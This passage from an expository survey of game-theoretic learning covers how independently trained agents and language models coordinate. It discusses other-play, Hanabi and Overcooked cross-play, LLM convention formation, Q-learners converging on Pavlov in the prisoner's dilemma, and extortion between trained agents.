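| One player's fall somewhat faster | For example, 2 for that player and 3.67 for the other |
| One player's fall much faster | Most likely 1 each |

In the second row, the players could repeat a cycle of three rounds in which both cooperate in the first two and the more demanding player defects in the third. In the third row, the less demanding player soon falls back on the hypothesis that anything can happen. It then defects forever, and the other player can do no better than defect too.

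The players must have compatible demands and also start the same cycle at the same time. For this, the proposal relies on hypotheses with passwords. Under such a hypothesis, if the player makes a certain series of moves, the password, its partner will then keep to a certain cycle for as long as the player does. If both players happen to finish their passwords together, each sees what it expected and has no reason to stop.

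The proved results concern a single learner. Suppose the partner's behaviour fits one of the learner's hypotheses, and every hypothesis is resettable, meaning that the player can always get back to the starting situation. Then, as the discount factor δ approaches 1, the learner earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The shortfall is at most

3(1 − δ)HN²R,

where H is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of situations that any of them distinguishes, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. With 100 hypotheses, ten situations and the usual payoffs, this is 150,000(1 − δ). To bring it below 0.1, the player must be patient enough to care about payoffs more than a million rounds away. The condition also excludes GRIM.

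It has not been proved that two haggling learners will cooperate. The conjecture is that in games such as the stag hunt, where one outcome is best for everyone, they find that outcome with a probability that approaches 1 as their hypotheses become more complex. This requires that passwords vary enough in length and that hypotheses with passwords keep a fixed share of the prior. The reasoning is that the number of passwords grows exponentially with their length, while the number of ways the players can be out of step grows much more slowly, so they should finish at the same time before they run out of passwords.

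The conjecture for two-player games in general is that play settles either near a Pareto-optimal outcome or into a pattern where one player protects itself against the worst case and the other plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players may also have used up many of their passwords by the time their demands become compatible.

Haggling can fail with three players even if everything goes as planned. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at a similar speed, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, although all three would be better off with (3, 3, 1).

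Haggling players don't need a shared oracle or the same prior. But hypotheses in this version can't assign probabilities, so if a partner defects at random in one round out of a hundred, the only hypotheses that fit are those that allow it to defect in any round.

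## Trained agents meeting unfamiliar partners

Most of the impossibility results so far rely on constructing a partner that defeats a given program. Developers usually train their programs, and those programs meet other trained agents that nobody designed to defeat them. Experiments can show how much of the difficulty remains when partners are trained this way.

Many of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and gradually becomes more likely to make the moves that earned more reward. In self-play, the program trains against a copy of itself. To test whether the trained agent works with other partners, researchers use cross-play, in which they repeat the training from a different random starting point, or seed, and pair agents from separate runs.

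### Separate training runs

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, so two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They could have scored 0.9 by both choosing the 0.9 lever, which stands out from the rest.

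Their remedy, other-play, in effect uses label neutrality as a training method by pairing an agent with a copy that sees interchangeable moves under randomly changed names. The agent can't count on the copy to pick the same arbitrary lever, so it learns to pull the one with a reward of 0.9.

Hu and colleagues also used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, can give only limited hints, and share a score of up to 25. Twelve self-play agents averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. Other-play raised the average between different agents to 15.32, and adding an extra training task raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

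In theory, a deterministic strategy never matches the moves of a copy of itself with the labels swapped. Two training runs rarely produce exact mirror images, so trained agents often fail to match each other, but not always.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues found that other-play can still leave players with a choice between equally good but incompatible plans. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds, scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a miss. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, both can repeat their move or both can switch, and either plan averages 0.5 over the two rounds. If one player repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. Goyal and Janssen had raised the same difficulty for rational players, and it also appeared in separate training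 runs.

To break the tie, Treutlein and colleagues trained up to 32 agents, scored each with a neural network generated from a fixed seed, and kept the highest-scoring one. Agents selected this way came close to the best possible result. But the developers have to share the seed, an arbitrary convention much like a shared reflective oracle. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem needed a new definition, in which developers may share general ideas about learning but not code, settings or seeds.

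Cross-play normally pairs agents from different runs of the same code, but independent developers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of other-play on the card game Yokai, with eight seeds each, and discarded the 11 versions that played badly with themselves. Agents from the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. This is a mild test because one team wrote all the versions and varied only the details of one algorithm.

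Extra signals can also help unfamiliar partners coordinate. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), separately trained agents have to pick the same card. They succeed when each can see what the other is attending to, while ordinary other-play gives them no basis for choosing the same card. The players in the theorems don't have this signal, because they see only each other's moves.

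### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human text, so they start with some idea of how people coordinate, which can mislead them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. Without an agreed code, a guess based on the light earns 0 on average, so she should show him the animal and secure a total of 5.

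Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would naturally mean cat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that it would naturally mean dog. Pairs of models generally scored well below 5. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it had paid to show the animal about 75 per cent of the time, but now it did so only 5 per cent of the time and otherwise switched the light on regardless of what it saw. Every total player matches its own copy, but the argument requires both copies to be deterministic and in the same position, and Alice and Bob have different roles.

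Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got much better results in other games by having newer models write programs to play them. They told each model to write a program that would do well with separately written ones, and gave it two hours to write, test and revise the program. The model got feedback only from self-play. They ran each model six times with differently worded instructions, and played 1,024 games for each pairing.

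In some kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked V2, players have to establish a convention as they play. In one such kitchen, agents trained by self-play reinforcement learning scored 145 with their own copies and −81 in cross-play, while programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172, respectively. Programs written by different models also worked together, and those by Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best.

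The programs behave somewhat like Leshno and Sudan's universal strategies. They signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it, and try another. But there is no proof of which partners they will match. Chirra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens, and that the programs also did well in two new ones. The models that wrote the programs are therefore unlikely to have simply memorised solutions. But they learned from similar data, so they may share assumptions about what an action usually means. Those assumptions could serve as the convention that strangers lack.

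The Hanabi results show why cross-play between agents trained by the same method is not enough. The last column gives scores with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players.

| Agent | With own copy | With a separate run | With the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that encourages random moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Fable 5.1 program, given only the rules | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
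| Fable 5.1 program, also given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

The hybrid learns by self-play, but its training also pushes it towards the moves that a GPT-6 Astra program would make. Like the members of the two incompatible societies, the agents in the first row match one another almost perfectly and fail with an outsider. These agents fail only because their conventions differ from the outsider's, whereas each member of those societies singles out one particular visitor.

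### Conventions in a population

In the original meeting problem, two people who both switch after every miss never meet. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, observed language models following nearly this rule. At each step, two agents drawn at random from 24 copies of one model play a game in which each names a letter. Each gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a miss. An agent has a record of its last five games but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

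In a version with two letters, Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 repeated their letter after 99.4 per cent of first-round matches and switched after 97.3 per cent of first-round misses. Groups still reach a common letter. With ten letters and up to 40 runs per model, all four models tested did so, three of them within about 15 rounds. Random pairing helps because two agents that have just failed to match will probably meet other partners next.

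Even two copies of Llama 3.1 that kept meeting would not swap letters forever. After they miss twice, one names M with probability 0.549 and the other with probability 0.848, so they match about 53 per cent of the time. Because the two copies have mirror-image records, a rule that treated the letters alike could achieve at most 50 per cent here. The model therefore does not treat the letters alike, although its first choices are almost evenly split. Its preference for M steers the group, and a test of single agents without any history would not reveal it.

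Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one of the two letters and added blind players that always named the other. Depending on the model and the letter, blind players had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group before everyone else adopted their choice. It took more of them to overturn the letter that the model favoured. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any blind players. Because every group consisted of copies of one model, the experiments do not show whether different models would settle on a common letter.

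### A learning rule that moves from defection to cooperation

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a standard learning rule can lead players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the total discounted payoff from each move in each situation, and usually makes the move with the higher estimate. After each round, it shifts the estimate for the move it made slightly towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the next situation. Here the situation is the pair of moves in the last round, so there are eight estimates, which both players share in self-play.

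In this example, T = 4, the discount factor is 0.6, and R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 as before. Both players have just defected, and they never experiment. After mutual defection, the estimates are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating.

1. Both players defect and earn 1 a round. The estimate of 5 falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Once it drops below 4, they cooperate.
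2. They now alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. The estimate of 7 falls towards 4.375. Once it drops below 6, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
3. From then on they always cooperate, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5.

They have learned the strategy known as Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

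The starting estimates have to be optimistic about cooperation. In this example, the estimate for cooperating must lie between 2.5 and 4.375 after mutual defection, and between 4.375 and 7.5 after mutual cooperation. The discount factor must also exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 here. With the usual T = 5, the ratio is 1 and no discount factor is high enough, because Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round and the defector loses no more in that round than it gained by defecting.

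Players who sometimes try the other move at random still reach Pavlov or the alternating strategy with high probability, as long as they experiment rarely and adjust their estimates slowly. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the players never reached cooperation when they experimented 20 per cent of the time.

The proof depends on self-play. When neither player experiments, both always make the same move as each other, so the learner only ever experiences mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It ends up acting like an embedded agent that is certain its partner is a copy, though it does no such reasoning. Against a stranger who always defects, Pavlov keeps returning to cooperation and averages 0.5 a round, when it could get 1 by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate estimates still cooperate most of the time, but have no proof for that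 case.

Economists worry about the same behaviour in pricing software, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where such software raised profit margins only if several competitors used it.

### Learning from a varied pool of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner −1. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated players with a one-round memory. Each of these players had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners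 had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced.

Over ten training runs, the learners came to cooperate with one another. They defected if they trained only with other learners, or if the researchers told them at the start who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to extortion. An agent trained against varied partners learned to adapt during a game, and a second agent trained only against it learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the two training methods, however, some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

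The random partners are much easier to learn than those in the impossibility theorems. Each probability is almost certain to be strictly between 0 and 1, so the chance of drawing GRIM is zero and no mistake has permanent consequences. These partners are flexible in de Farias and Megiddo's sense. The learners that cooperated had also trained together, so the result does not show how they would treat a learner from a separate run.

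Language models often cooperate in this game without special training. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), pairs of models could exchange messages and did not know how long the game would last. With the usual payoffs, average cooperation rates stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when the end is unknown, as it is for two GRIM players. If both players knew that round 15 was the last, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium would be to defect in every round. The experiment also differs from the setting of the theorems because it allowed messages.

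Researchers can use fixed partners to test how a model would respond to a defection, which high cooperation rates do not show. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses four of them in ten-round games, with 30 runs per condition: tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. None of these punishes forever. A model that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates loses 1 point in total, unless it defects in the last round. Against GRIM, which punishes forever, a defection in the first round would reduce the best possible total from 32, for defecting only in the last round, to 14. Success against the four partners would therefore be weak evidence of how a model would do against the unforgiving partners that make the theorems hard.

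### The developers' own game

Developers who build their agents separately are also playing a coordination game. Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule independent designers should agree on, for example if several companies make self-driving cars that will meet on the road. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this as a game in which each player chooses a learning algorithm. In 2020, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk raised the problem for developers whose interests only partly agree. Such developers may build agents for different equilibria or give them incompatible priors.

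Kalai and Lehrer's example, in which each player plans to cooperate until a chosen round, shows how priors can clash. Suppose a developer can choose between two priors. A hopeful agent gives 20 per cent probability to its partner never defecting first, which is enough to make it cooperate until betrayed. A wary agent is nearly certain that its partner will first defect in round 10, so it defects in round 9. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the developers face this game:

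| | Hopeful | Wary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 3, 3 | 2.10, 2.31 |
| Wary | 2.31, 2.10 | 2.14, 2.14 |

This is a stag hunt. Both developers do best if both choose the hopeful prior, but a developer who expects the other to choose the wary prior should choose it too. If each prior gives some weight to every plan, it contains a grain of truth in all four combinations of choices, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not determine which one the developers should choose.

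A shared text can help with such choices. When Hayler and colleagues gave their models a short statement of general principles for coordination, the models consistently paid to show the animal. In Hanabi, a description of human conventions raised the Fable 5.1 programs' score with the bot from 14.87 to 20.25. Developers could agree on a text like this without sharing code or training their agents together.

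Agreement is harder when developers want different outcomes. With one of the training methods used by Weis and colleagues, the extortionate agent earned about 1.25 a round against the adaptive one, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. So each developer would prefer to supply the extortionate agent and have the other supply the adaptive one. If both supply extortionate agents and stop training them before they meet, the agents can't adjust to each other through further training, which helped produce cooperation in the experiment.
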